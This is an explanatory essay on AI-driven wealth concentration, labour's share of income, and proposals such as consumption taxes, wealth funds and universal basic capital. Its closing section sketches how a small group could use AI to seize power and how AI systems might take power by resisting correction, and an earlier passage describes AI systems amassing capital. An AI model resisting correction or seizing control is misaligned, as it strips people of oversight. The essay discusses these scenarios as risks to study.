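Small differences in growth are enough to produce extreme concentration. Suppose that two families start with $1 million each, and that one fortune grows at 10% a year and the other at 5%. After 50 years the first family's share of their combined wealth is

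$$\frac{1.10^{50}}{1.10^{50} + 1.05^{50}} \approx \frac{117.4}{117.4 + 11.5} \approx 91\%$$

After 100 years the first family holds about 99% of the two families' combined wealth, even though the second family has about 130 times what it started with. The same gap opens if both families earn 10% and the second spends half of its return each year. Periodic losses would slow this a good deal. If the first family lost half its fortune every 25 years, it would hold about 72% after 50 years.

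Income and wealth are already very unequal in the United States. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help make robots. The richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%, so the Gini coefficient for shares is probably well above 0.9.

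Richer investors also have access to better investments. New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when ordinary savers cannot invest in them, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Today the founders of these companies are often new to wealth, so their fortunes can overtake older ones. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are machines with owners. AI could also narrow the gap by helping small savers pool their money and judge private companies, but Trammell and Patel don't claim to know by how much.

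Inheritance would matter more in a fully automated economy because nobody could rebuild a lost fortune by working. Today, if parents squander their money, their children can still earn a good living, for example as doctors. After full automation, the children would have only whatever money was left, so families would have a strong reason to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

Attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up wealthy. Suppose a repeated bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each round makes it grow by about 2% a round in the long run. Staking half makes it shrink by about 3% a round, and staking everything soon leads to ruin. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, recommends staking a fifth in this case. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate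 and can make the same investments, people who follow something close to this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is scathing about the essay but agrees that its conclusion follows "very, very obviously" from its premises. Steady differences in growth eventually produce extreme concentration of wealth if nothing interrupts them. But the five premises are forecasts, and any of them could turn out to be wrong.

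### Work that people want people to do

In fields such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods, the person doing the work is part of what the customer is buying. Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that Starbucks could have automated its cafés years ago, but found that using fewer workers and more machinery was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

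His main argument comes from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the money they saved on other things. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, people may likewise spend more on each other. American households in the richest fifth spend 4.3 times as much in total as those in the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas and his colleagues also had people bid on art prints. A print made by a person was worth 44% more to bidders if it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for one made by AI.

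These results are good evidence that some demand for human work would survive, but much weaker evidence that it would support most people. Rich families may pay for tutors because no machine yet teaches as well, and we can't infer much about nursing from bids for art prints. Imas himself said in the June podcast that economists lack the data to know which jobs customers would pay extra to keep human. In his essay he allows that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that it would stay substantial.

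Trammell gave a historical counterexample in the same conversation. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that automation would satisfy everyone's need for horses, yoghurt and yurts, and people would then spend all their money on singers. Instead, machines made thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could have the same effect if it invents products faster than people tire of them.

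Saving also limits what people can earn from human services. Patel pointed out that people would buy from the machine economy, but machines would not buy services such as a human barista's. Suppose people spend 40% of their budgets on human services, but owners reinvest so much that consumption is only 10% of all income. Wages are then 40% of 10%, or 4% of income. If consumption were 60% of income, wages would be 24%. A preference for human services therefore protects the labour share much less when the largest owners save nearly everything, as they do in the economy Trammell and Patel describe.

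### Bottlenecks and worn-out machines

High returns on capital may not last. Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income vanishes only if capital keeps earning more than its depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, no matter how much capital accumulates. A lasting shortage of something like land could break this condition. So could rapid progress, because next year's AI makes this year's chips less valuable. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose about 30% of their value a year.

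Easy substitution of machines for workers does not by itself reduce labour's share of income to zero. The outcome also depends on how quickly machines lose value and what return savers want. In the production formula, when $\rho$ is above zero, the yearly return on capital before depreciation falls as capital accumulates, but never below $a^{1/\rho}$. With $a$ at 0.4 and $\rho$ at 0.5, this floor is 16%. If machines lose 10% of their value a year and savers want 4% after depreciation, they need a return of 14%. This is below the floor, so they keep adding capital indefinitely and the labour share tends to zero. If machines lose 30% a year, savers need 34%, and they stop adding capital when there is about 78% more of it per worker than at the start. Labour then still receives about 53% of income. These numbers are invented, and better technology would raise the floor.

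A shortage of something other than labour might only move income from one group of owners to another. Owners of land and other natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, but Trammell and Patel expect them to receive nearly all of it if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. This would hurt robot owners without helping people who have only their labour to sell.

The companies that write the AI software might also earn less than people expect. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, assume that software can spread to all available hardware almost at once, while chips and robots take time to build. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, software's share of income may rise sharply at first, but it then falls toward zero as physical capital's share rises toward 100%. A company that owns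 both the software and the hardware could still do very well.

Automation that destroys wages too quickly could run short of money, because part of the saving that pays for machines comes from wages. This risk lasts until "automation breakaway", Edhan and Hellman's term for the point where further automation no longer needs workers' saving. Suppose workers earn 60 and save 10%, owners earn 40 and save 30%, and further automation requires an investment of 15. Owners save 12, so the other 3 must come from workers. If 10 units of income move from wages to owners, the owners save 15 and can fund all of it themselves. After that point, automation could still be funded even if wages fell to zero, as long as owners' saving keeps up with the growing cost of further automation.

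### Property that owners cannot keep

Mowshowitz's strongest complaint is that Trammell and Patel take property rights for granted. Their argument requires courts, or something like them, to respect people's property claims indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He finds this especially odd in an essay that also recommends heavy taxes on wealth.

In 1780 the property of French nobles looked secure. Many had a legal right to payments from peasants and were excused from some taxes, although royal officials had taken over much of the local government that had once helped to justify these privileges. In August 1789 the National Assembly voted to end the privileges. By 1793 revolutionaries had cancelled the remaining payments without compensation and were selling the land of nobles who had fled abroad. Owners of automated factories could look as dispensable as those nobles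 if they received most of the country's income and did nothing that anyone needed. The nobles' legal titles still had some value, though. Many families kept their land or bought it back, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated those who had lost estates.

A democratic government could take a milder course and tax large fortunes. In the example of the two families, a yearly tax of about 4.5% on the first family's wealth would keep the fortunes equal. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier because there would be less need to reward hard work, but also harder because owners could move their investments abroad quickly. The premise that there will be little redistribution is therefore the least secure of the five, if voters still have the power to change that.

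### Machines that save for themselves

People might also lose their wealth to AI systems without theft. Mowshowitz argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, those instructed to seek the highest returns will end up with most of the capital. Barring them from owning property would make it hard for them to trade and sign contracts, and so make them less useful. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit adds that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that ordinary investors can't easily identify and that AI systems would understand first.

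The arithmetic of the two families also applies to AI systems that own capital. Suppose that AI systems start with 1% of all capital, and that they and human owners both earn 10% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the AI systems spend nothing, the AI systems own half of all capital after about 99 years. A law against AI ownership would formally prevent this, but an AI that manages a company for inattentive shareholders could control the company's capital without owning it.

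Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual human–TAI economy", in which autonomous AI systems keep their own earnings, respect human property and build up physical capital alongside people. The human part of the economy keeps running but grows much more slowly than the AI part, so its share of the total tends to zero. Inequality among humans may rise at first and then fall, because the income from the boom no longer goes to any of them.

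This is one scenario from a policy survey that leaves saving behaviour and market rules largely unspecified. If capital owned by AI systems keeps growing faster than capital owned by people, the human share must tend to zero. But we can only forecast whether AI systems will be allowed to keep their earnings, whether they will want to, and whether they will respect human property. According to the paper, the human and AI economies might compete for energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI could then take everything. If it did not, people could still be much richer than they are now, even with a shrinking share.

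### Countries without machines

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once factories no longer need workers, because cheap labour will no longer attract investment. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

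Suppose that wages are close to zero, there are no transfers, and capital earns 10% a year. A country with $300,000 of capital per person then has an annual income of about $30,000 per person, and a country with $15,000 has about $1,500. If both save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return, the first stays 20 times richer however fast they grow. Returns could be higher in the richer country, which would widen the gap, or the poorer country could save a larger fraction of its income, which would narrow it.

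A country with no AI companies, chip factories or data centres might still have natural resources that AI needs. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But only about 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources, so the poorest countries would not become rich even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also often own a country's resources already. In South Africa they own about half, according to Trammell and Patel.

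Foreign ownership also allows output to boom without making residents much richer. If automated plants in a poor country earn $50 billion a year for their owners, and foreigners own 80% of them, residents receive $10 billion before any tax. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to residents whether the rest goes to foreign shareholders or to autonomous AI. Their model leaves out income from investments abroad, so it understates residents' incomes in countries whose citizens own many foreign shares, though most people in poor countries own none.

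Human services are also a less promising source of income there. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, whose citizens can afford to pay each other for attention and care. A country that has lived by exporting cheap goods could lose its foreign customers to machines, and its own citizens may have too little money to replace those customers.

*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) argues that people in the Global South could be excluded from the economy well before full automation. The paper defines the Global South as regions with large populations, low incomes and little control over technology. It hypothesises that automated systems for lending, insurance and purchasing will favour people whose identity and transactions can be checked. A market trader who keeps no digital records may be refused a loan, even though her job has not been automated. Her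 business then stays small, and she produces no records that would help her next application.

Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best one, cheap expert advice, education and medical help reach everyone, and where someone is born stops mattering. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor countries' labour or markets and take only their land and minerals. Lechuga López and Lara fear that people in poor countries would then be left out, rather than exploited for their work as they were under colonialism. They think the most plausible future is a harsher version of the present, in which inequality deepens gradually, without an obvious crisis.

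Their paper has no formal model and does not test the hypothesis, so all three futures are forecasts. AI could also make it easier to lend to informal workers, for instance by using a trader's phone payments to assess her business. But the paper is right to consider people as well as national averages. A wealthy family in Lagos with shares in foreign chip makers would gain from automation much as a family in California would, while a trader a few streets away who owns no shares and has fewer customers could become poorer.

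## Proposals for sharing the wealth

Under existing rules, a trader in Lagos who owns no shares has no claim on what machines earn. Anyone who wants to give her one has to decide where the money will come from and in what form she will receive it. Trammell told Patel that these two decisions are worth keeping separate. A government could, for example, raise money with a broad tax, buy shares in Anthropic and give them to everyone. He thought this would probably be better than expropriating a single company that happens to be well known.

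### From charity to kill switches

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) leave taxes aside and sort the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces their income.

Of the ways to share the wealth, philanthropy gives people who own no robots the least. Under this arrangement, robot owners pay everyone else something each year because the owners value each other's cooperation and have come to expect these payments from one another. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since a quarrel among the owners could end it.

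Under a universal basic income (UBI), the state pays everyone cash. People influence the machines only as voters, by choosing politicians who can tax and regulate companies that do business in their country. A sovereign wealth fund gives them slightly more control, because the state owns shares and can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws. It also receives dividends wherever the companies operate. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend. Norway's helps pay for public services, which is closer to "universal basic services", a scheme in which the state would provide all necessities, including food and housing, for free.

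With universal basic capital, each person owns shares, votes them and receives the dividends without going through the state. Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal would also give each citizen some actual equipment, fitted with a device that let her redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. People who no longer had labour to withhold in a strike could switch off machines instead. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that putting such devices in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. A hacker who gained control of them could black out a city. They include the idea mainly to show where the principle leads.

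The order is only approximate. If 340 million Americans held equal parts of a 5% stake in a company, each would have about one vote in 6.8 billion, and few would bother to use it. A state fund could vote the whole 5% at once. But Imas prefers individual ownership because shareholders have property of their own, while the fund answers to the government. He told Patel that if people depend on a cheque for their basic needs, it matters a great deal who is in power. Whether a government that would cancel the cheque would respect the shares depends more on politics than economics.

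### Why not just send cash

A state that wants everyone to own capital could hand out assets, or it could give people money and let them buy their own. People given money could choose bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or they could buy nothing and rely on the next payment. Trammell and Ho compare the state's choice to the debate over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps, and give three reasons why a state might prefer to hand out assets.

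People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they grew up when they could always go back to work. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them quickly for very little. A state can forbid such sales, much as Americans cannot borrow against their future Social Security payments, but that would also stop someone from selling shares to pay for an operation.

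Ownership also affects other people. If a few people own most of the world's autonomous drones, they may be able to threaten everyone else, so a person who sells her shares to a billionaire makes her neighbours slightly less safe. Trammell and Ho liken this to the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protects even those who own no guns. This reason seems the best of the three, because it doesn't assume that people are bad at looking after themselves. A sensible person might sell, since she gets the whole price and bears only a tiny part of the danger.

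The third reason is scale. Large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot, and one fund costs less to run than millions of separate accounts. It can also vote its shares without organising millions of owners. But scale is an argument for a state fund, and a state fund that owned a fifth of every company would concentrate a great deal of control.

One apparent advantage of shares over a payment fixed in dollars is that they grow with the economy. If output rises a hundredfold, a fixed UBI that began as 10% of output falls to 0.1%. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying a UBI to total output or total capital. That would remove much of the difference in income between a UBI and a shareholding, as long as the legislature keeps to the formula.

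### What is left to tax

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If wages are 60% of output and the average tax on them is 30%, the state receives 18% of output. If wages fall to 6% of output, the same tax raises only 1.8%, while more people need support.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe two stages of an economy transformed by AI. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy makes. They argue that the main tax at this stage should be on consumption. Everyone would pay the same rate and receive an equal payment, so people who spend little would get back more than they pay in tax.

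Unlike a tax on investment income, a tax on consumption need not discourage saving. Suppose a woman has $1,000. With a 25% sales tax, she can buy goods worth $800 before tax. If she waits a year and earns 5%, she has $1,050 and can buy goods worth $840, which is still 5% more. A 25% tax on her investment income would instead cut her gain from waiting to 3.75%.

In general, a constant consumption tax at rate $\tau_C$ has the same effect as a tax on wages and a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at the rate

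$$\frac{\tau_C}{1+\tau_C}$$

A 25% consumption tax reduces what existing wealth can buy by 20%, so it acts partly as a levy on that wealth. This part of the tax still matters when there are no wages, because people who became rich before the tax began pay it whenever they spend. A government could impose such a levy openly instead, but Korinek and Lockwood think this impractical, since investors who had seen one surprise levy would expect another.

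Today, the main limit on redistribution is that high taxes discourage work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, that limit disappears, and a high enough consumption tax could bring everyone's consumption arbitrarily close to equal. The remaining limits would be evasion, the cost of collection, and production at home, because a family whose own robot cooked and sewed would pay less tax than one that bought its meals and clothes.

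Some capital income is also safe to tax heavily. Economists distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to invest, from rent, which is anything above it. The owner of a radio frequency or a satellite's orbital slot did not create it, so taxing the rent from it does not reduce the supply. The same applies to monopoly profits. Korinek and Lockwood would tax such income at high rates, but they warn that rent is hard to tell apart from a fair reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

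This distinction also explains their view of taxes on AI itself. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and some reformers would tax each one. Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax on households, where it works like any other sales tax, but would exempt businesses. If a hospital paid tax on the tokens it used to read scans, it would have a reason to use less AI even where AI did the job better. Value-added taxes already let businesses reclaim what they pay, so governments would not need a new system. A tax set as a percentage of the price would also work better than a fixed charge as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1.

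Taxes on robots and computing hardware fall on investment, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly keep them for the second stage. Their one exception, from Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz, is that a robot tax can push companies towards inventions that help workers instead of replacing them while people's labour is still valuable. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is more favourable to robot taxes. It recommends one alongside a larger levy on the value that AI produces, a wealth tax, and a policy of keeping computing hardware in the country. In its simulations, combining all these instruments raises the most revenue.

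### Harvesting the machines

A consumption tax raises too little if the owners of AI reinvest nearly everything they earn. If consumption falls to 10% of output, a 25% tax on it raises only 2.5% of output. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems, or a few people who already have all they want, own most capital and use it mainly to build more. To share in this wealth, other people must then tax capital directly.

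Korinek and Lockwood treat the AI economy like a growing tree from which people take a harvest. If people cut too much now, there will be little tree left later. In the model, an AI entity owns all capital, $K_t$ in year $t$. Each unit of capital becomes $A$ units by the end of the year, counting both new output and what remains of the old capital. The AI spends a fixed fraction, $1-\gamma$, on aims of its own that benefit no human and that the state cannot tax. The state takes a fraction $\tau$ of the rest for people to consume, and whatever is left becomes next year's capital:

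$$c_t = \tau\gamma A K_t, \qquad K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\gamma A K_t$$

People value consumption by its logarithm, so that each doubling is equally welcome, and they count next year's wellbeing at $\beta$ times this year's. Adding up all future years, and leaving out everything that $\tau$ cannot change, gives

$$U = \frac{\ln\tau}{1-\beta} + \frac{\beta\ln(1-\tau)}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger fraction each year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. $U$ is highest when

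$$\tau^* = 1-\beta$$

The best rate equals the human discount rate, the rate at which people mark down the future. If people value next year at 96% of this year, the best rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is ($A$) or how much it keeps for itself ($\gamma$). Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also means people will be richer later and need the extra less. With logarithmic preferences, these two effects cancel exactly.

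The 4% tax applies to all the capital, not just the profit on it. Suppose $100 of AI capital grows to $120 in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax on the $120 takes $4.80, which is 24% of the $20 gain. The table shows the effect of other rates.

| Tax rate | People's consumption in the first year | Yearly change in AI capital | Consumption 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | +15% | $81 |
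| 11% | $13.20 | +7% | $49 |
| 50% | $60.00 | −40% | less than one cent |

Korinek and Lockwood get the 11% rate for people who care more about keeping consumption even over time. These people will be much richer later, so they want to use some of that wealth sooner. They would be better off at 11% than at 4% for about 13 years and worse off after that. Because a small change in the assumptions nearly triples the rate, 4% is better read as an example than as a recommendation.

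A very patient society, with $\beta$ at 0.99, would take only 1%. That would be hard on people who had just lost their wages and needed income immediately. The model also has only one human consumer, representing everyone, and an AI that pays whatever the state demands. It leaves out how a state could collect tax from systems that might be cleverer than its inspectors. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which already applies to entities that are not people. But governments now design that tax largely to exempt the normal return on capital, which a harvesting tax would have to include.

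### Pledges and public funds

Korinek and Lockwood also favour some measures before either stage begins, including public wealth funds and universal basic capital, which they regard as insurance. A fund of AI shares becomes valuable if AI replaces most workers, just as wages and the taxes on them collapse. The fund earns little if AI stalls, but people then keep their jobs.

Another early step is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. Korinek and Lockwood describe it as a voluntary commitment by AI companies to share exceptional returns. Suppose a company promises to share 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. In a $120 trillion world economy, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. If the company made a $2.2 trillion profit, far more than any company has ever made, it would pay $200 billion, or about $24 for each person alive. It could pay less by spending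 more on research or paying large fees to a sister company, since both reduce its reported profit.

AI companies have started to make their own proposals. In an essay introduction reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), Andy Hall of the Hoover Institution reports that policy memos from OpenAI and Anthropic propose public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a modernised tax system. Anthropic has published ideas in nine categories, including fiscal policy, and admits that it does not know which policies will be best.

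Hall thinks the companies cannot settle the matter in advance. In his view, people usually extract a social contract from the powerful, who do not hand one down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants. He also argues that nobody knows whether AI will cause large job losses. He expects a real backlash only if the public clearly blames AI and unemployment rises by about two percentage points, a figure he offers as a hypothesis. He would rather the companies measure AI's effects until then. His first argument is a good reason for legislatures to set the terms of any fund, but it does not show that a fund is a bad idea. His second is weaker, because uncertainty is a reason to have insurance, and companies can measure job losses while a legislature sets up a fund.

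Some companies and their owners have gone beyond memos and offered shares. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" meant to solve problems that AI causes, and Elon Musk intends to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX, which combines AI with space business. Both are gifts, so in Trammell and Ho's terms they begin as philanthropy. Musk's would become a very small amount of universal basic capital for the children who received a share. Anthropic's fund, as Mint describes it, would spend money on problems rather than give anyone a claim to income. The plan Altman discussed with Senator Sanders, for the public to own part of AI companies, could become either a state fund or universal basic capital, depending on who held the shares.

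### What the shares would pay

Suppose a public fund holds AI shares worth $800 billion. That could be 5% of companies worth $16 trillion in total, or half of companies worth $1.6 trillion. Divided among 340 million Americans, the shares come to about $2,350 each. If the fund pays out 4% a year, each person receives about $94 a year.

| Value of the fund's shares | Per American | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment if everyone alive has a share |
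|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (5% of a $1 trillion company) | $147 | $6 | $0.24 |
| $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 | $4 |
| $80 trillion ($800 billion after growing a hundredfold) | $235,000 | $9,400 | $390 |

A hundredfold rise would turn the scheme's token payment into a substantial income. A family of four would get about $37,600 a year. But a single adult who had lost her job would still get less than the roughly $15,000 a year that full-time work at the US federal minimum wage pays. The fund would need $170 trillion to give every American $20,000 a year at the same 4%.

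The rise would also take time. Shares that gain 10% a year need 48 years to grow a hundredfold, and shares that gain 30% a year need about 18. Someone who loses her job in the second year would need money long before the payments grew that large. The company may also issue new shares to pay for data centres, which would reduce the fund's stake below 5% unless it bought more.

How much the public gains also depends on how the fund gets its shares. If companies give them away, the public gains whatever happens. If the state buys them, taxpayers first have to pay an average of $2,350 each, at a price that already reflects what investors expect of AI. The shares would then rise a hundredfold only if AI did far better than the market had predicted. Buying them could still be worthwhile as insurance, because people are also most likely to lose their wages if AI does that well.

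A basic income large enough to live on needs more money much sooner. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) calculated how productive AI would have to be for its profits to pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output without new taxes. In a $30 trillion economy with 340 million people, that is about $9,700 each, close to what the fund would pay after its hundredfold rise. In his model, AI would have to be about five or six times as productive as existing automation, even if no new jobs appeared. Governments could lower this threshold by taking a larger share of AI profits for the public.

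*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds a conflict between paying people now and saving for them. If the state pays out revenue as it comes in, measured inequality is lowest, but the public owns nothing. If the state puts the money into a fund, the country buys back some ownership from foreigners, but inequality stays higher in the near term. The paper leaves the choice to politics, which is reasonable because the answer depends on how badly people need the money today.

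### How DeepMind's economists compared the options

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies by what each would do for people's welfare and resilience, whether it would give people agency and democratic power, whether a government could carry it out, and whether it would hold up across different economic futures. Agency deserves its own test because a UBI and a shareholding that each pay $10,000 a year are equally good for welfare but differ in how much control they give people.

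A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies on labour, welfare and taxation, in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. Several automated agents evaluated the policies. The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

A negative income tax combines a guaranteed minimum with a tax on earnings. Suppose the minimum is $15,000 and the tax rate is 50%. A person who earns nothing gets $15,000. If she earns $20,000, she pays $10,000 in tax and ends up with $25,000, so she is still better off working. At $30,000, the tax equals the payment, and above that she pays more than she receives. If wages disappear altogether, everyone receives the full $15,000 and the tax on earnings raises nothing, so the scheme becomes a UBI that some other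 tax must fund. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax protects people from the day it becomes law, while universal basic capital takes time to produce returns, and he expects countries to end up with a combination of policies.

In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best policy for that future would have done. A cautious planner picks the "least regret" policy, the one whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

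| Policy | Mild disruption | Almost no human work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90 | 10 | 75 |
| Negative income tax | 75 | 60 | 25 |
| Universal basic capital | 50 | 85 | 40 |

The negative income tax wins here although it is best in neither future. But a government could cancel it when people had no work to fall back on. If someone lowered its score in the second future from 60 to 40 for that reason, its largest regret would rise to 45 and universal basic capital would win. The method therefore depends heavily on scores that nobody can check, since no country has ever had an economy without work.

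Automated evaluation doesn't solve this problem. If the agents are language models trained on much the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently. Most of the writing on welfare policy in their training data is about societies where most adults work. The agents can compare many policies quickly and consistently, which helps identify options that do badly everywhere, but a narrow win for one policy would mean little. The researchers work for a company that would pay many of these taxes, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the exercise, though not evidence of bias.

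Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, take a more conventional approach. They examine scenarios for the United States with different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share, and consider the federal debt and possible fiscal responses in each. They do not identify a single best response, which may be an advantage when the scenarios differ so much.

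### Countries without AI companies, and companies that leave

Most of these schemes assume a rich country that has AI companies and can make them pay. That assumption fails for a tailor in a poor country with 20 million people, no AI companies and output of about $1,000 per person a year. Korinek calls the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem.

The government of a poor country with 20 million people and an annual output of $20 billion could pay a basic income, but it has little to tax. It can charge sales tax on AI services that foreign companies sell to its residents. If each resident spends $50 a year on them, a 20% tax raises $10 per person. A national fund that pays out 4% a year would need $25,000 per person to give everyone $1,000 a year. That is $500 billion in total, or 25 years of the country's entire output. Growiec and colleagues say that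 if machines could do all work, the world would need a globally administered universal basic income, but no existing body has the power to tax the machines' owners to fund it.

Cash payments would be hard to fund even for a large country with a growing economy. Mint estimates that giving ₹1,000 a month to every Indian adult who earns too little to pay income tax would cost over ₹11 trillion a year. It suggests instead giving citizens small portfolios of shares in state-owned enterprises and state-aided startups, and encouraging them to keep the shares for the dividends. This would cost less at first, but those companies may not be the ones that profit from AI. Patel raised the same worry about American schemes, asking what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some random robotics company took over. Owning shares in a wide range of companies reduces that risk, but for India or the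 tailor's country, it would mean buying mostly foreign shares.

If an American AI company moved its headquarters and data centres to a Gulf state, America would lose most of what it collected on the company's profits and capital, including any harvesting tax. It could still tax what Americans buy from the company. Trammell and Ho point out that a state fund or individual shareholders would also keep their shares and continue to receive dividends.

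That protection has gaps. The new host can tax the profits before the company pays dividends. If the company earns $100 billion and pays it all out, the owners of a 5% stake receive $5 billion, but only $3.5 billion if the host first takes 30%. The founders could also leave the old company where it is, start a new one abroad and take the best engineers with them. The public would still own 5% of the old company, but that company would matter less each year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that even with every policy in use, foreigners end up with about half of the capital stock.

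| Scheme | The tailor | The company that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Receives whatever donors choose to send | Pays if it still wants to |
| Basic income from taxes on profits or capital | Receives little, because her state has little to tax | Stops paying most of the tax |
| Basic income from taxes on consumption | Receives a few dollars from AI services sold in her country | Still pays tax on sales to residents |
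| Sovereign wealth fund | Gains if her state can afford foreign shares | Still pays dividends to the state, after the new host's taxes |
| Universal basic capital | Gains if somebody gives her foreign shares | Still pays dividends to each owner, after the new host's taxes |
| Kill switches | Gains only if she owns equipment fitted with one | Can escape by building new equipment without switches |

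Shares do better than taxes in both cases because dividends can cross borders. An American fund could pay the tailor almost as easily as it could pay someone in Ohio, but American voters would have to agree. If the $800 billion fund grew a hundredfold and paid everyone in the world equally, each American would receive about $390 a year instead of $9,400.

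## Who would hold power

American voters could agree to share an AI fund with the tailor one year and vote to stop the next. Every scheme for sharing wealth depends on who has control, meaning the ability to make, block or later revise decisions for a whole society. A legislature makes a decision when it passes a tax, workers can block one with a general strike, and voters can revise one by replacing the government.

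Wealth does not bring control by itself, and even a penniless conscript has some power because he can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Legal rights limit a ruler only if somebody is able and willing to enforce them against him. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech, but Stalin's police shot people who used it. So it helps to ask who could remove the people in charge under any arrangement, and how.

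### Seizure by a small group

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government and sent tanks into Moscow. A special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters have always needed the help of people who might refuse, but with advanced AI they might not:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of soldiers, police officers, programmers and officials.
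2. A few people gain command of these systems. They may run the government or company that owns them, or they may have secretly trained the systems to be loyal to them.
3. The group uses the systems to plan, break into computers and build weapons, without recruiting many people.
4. When the group acts, nobody whose help it needs is in a position to refuse.
5. The same systems then protect the group from everyone else.

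Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If AI does the work of 490 of them and never exposes the plot, the chance rises to about 90%. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so they would not provide 490 separate checks. This could also help the public, because a model that reliably refuses to help with a coup would be a better safeguard than 490 people who might each expose it, as long as the plotters can't retrain the model.

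Secrecy would make it easier to seize power. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An AI project could be hidden in the same way from the people who are supposed to oversee it.

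*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions after human-level AI as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very serious. It seems sensible to think about coups the same way, because the plotters would need AI that can replace soldiers and is much better than the AI of anyone who might resist them. A coup becomes much harder if several companies and branches of government have equally capable systems and outsiders can check whom each system obeys.

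AI systems could also take power for themselves. If their makers fail to give them the intended goals, systems with access to weapons, money and computers might use these resources to stop people from correcting the mistake. The steps would resemble a coup, except that no human would end up in command. Human plotters could cause this by accident, since they would have to give control of an army to AI systems they may not have had time to test.

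### Losing influence gradually

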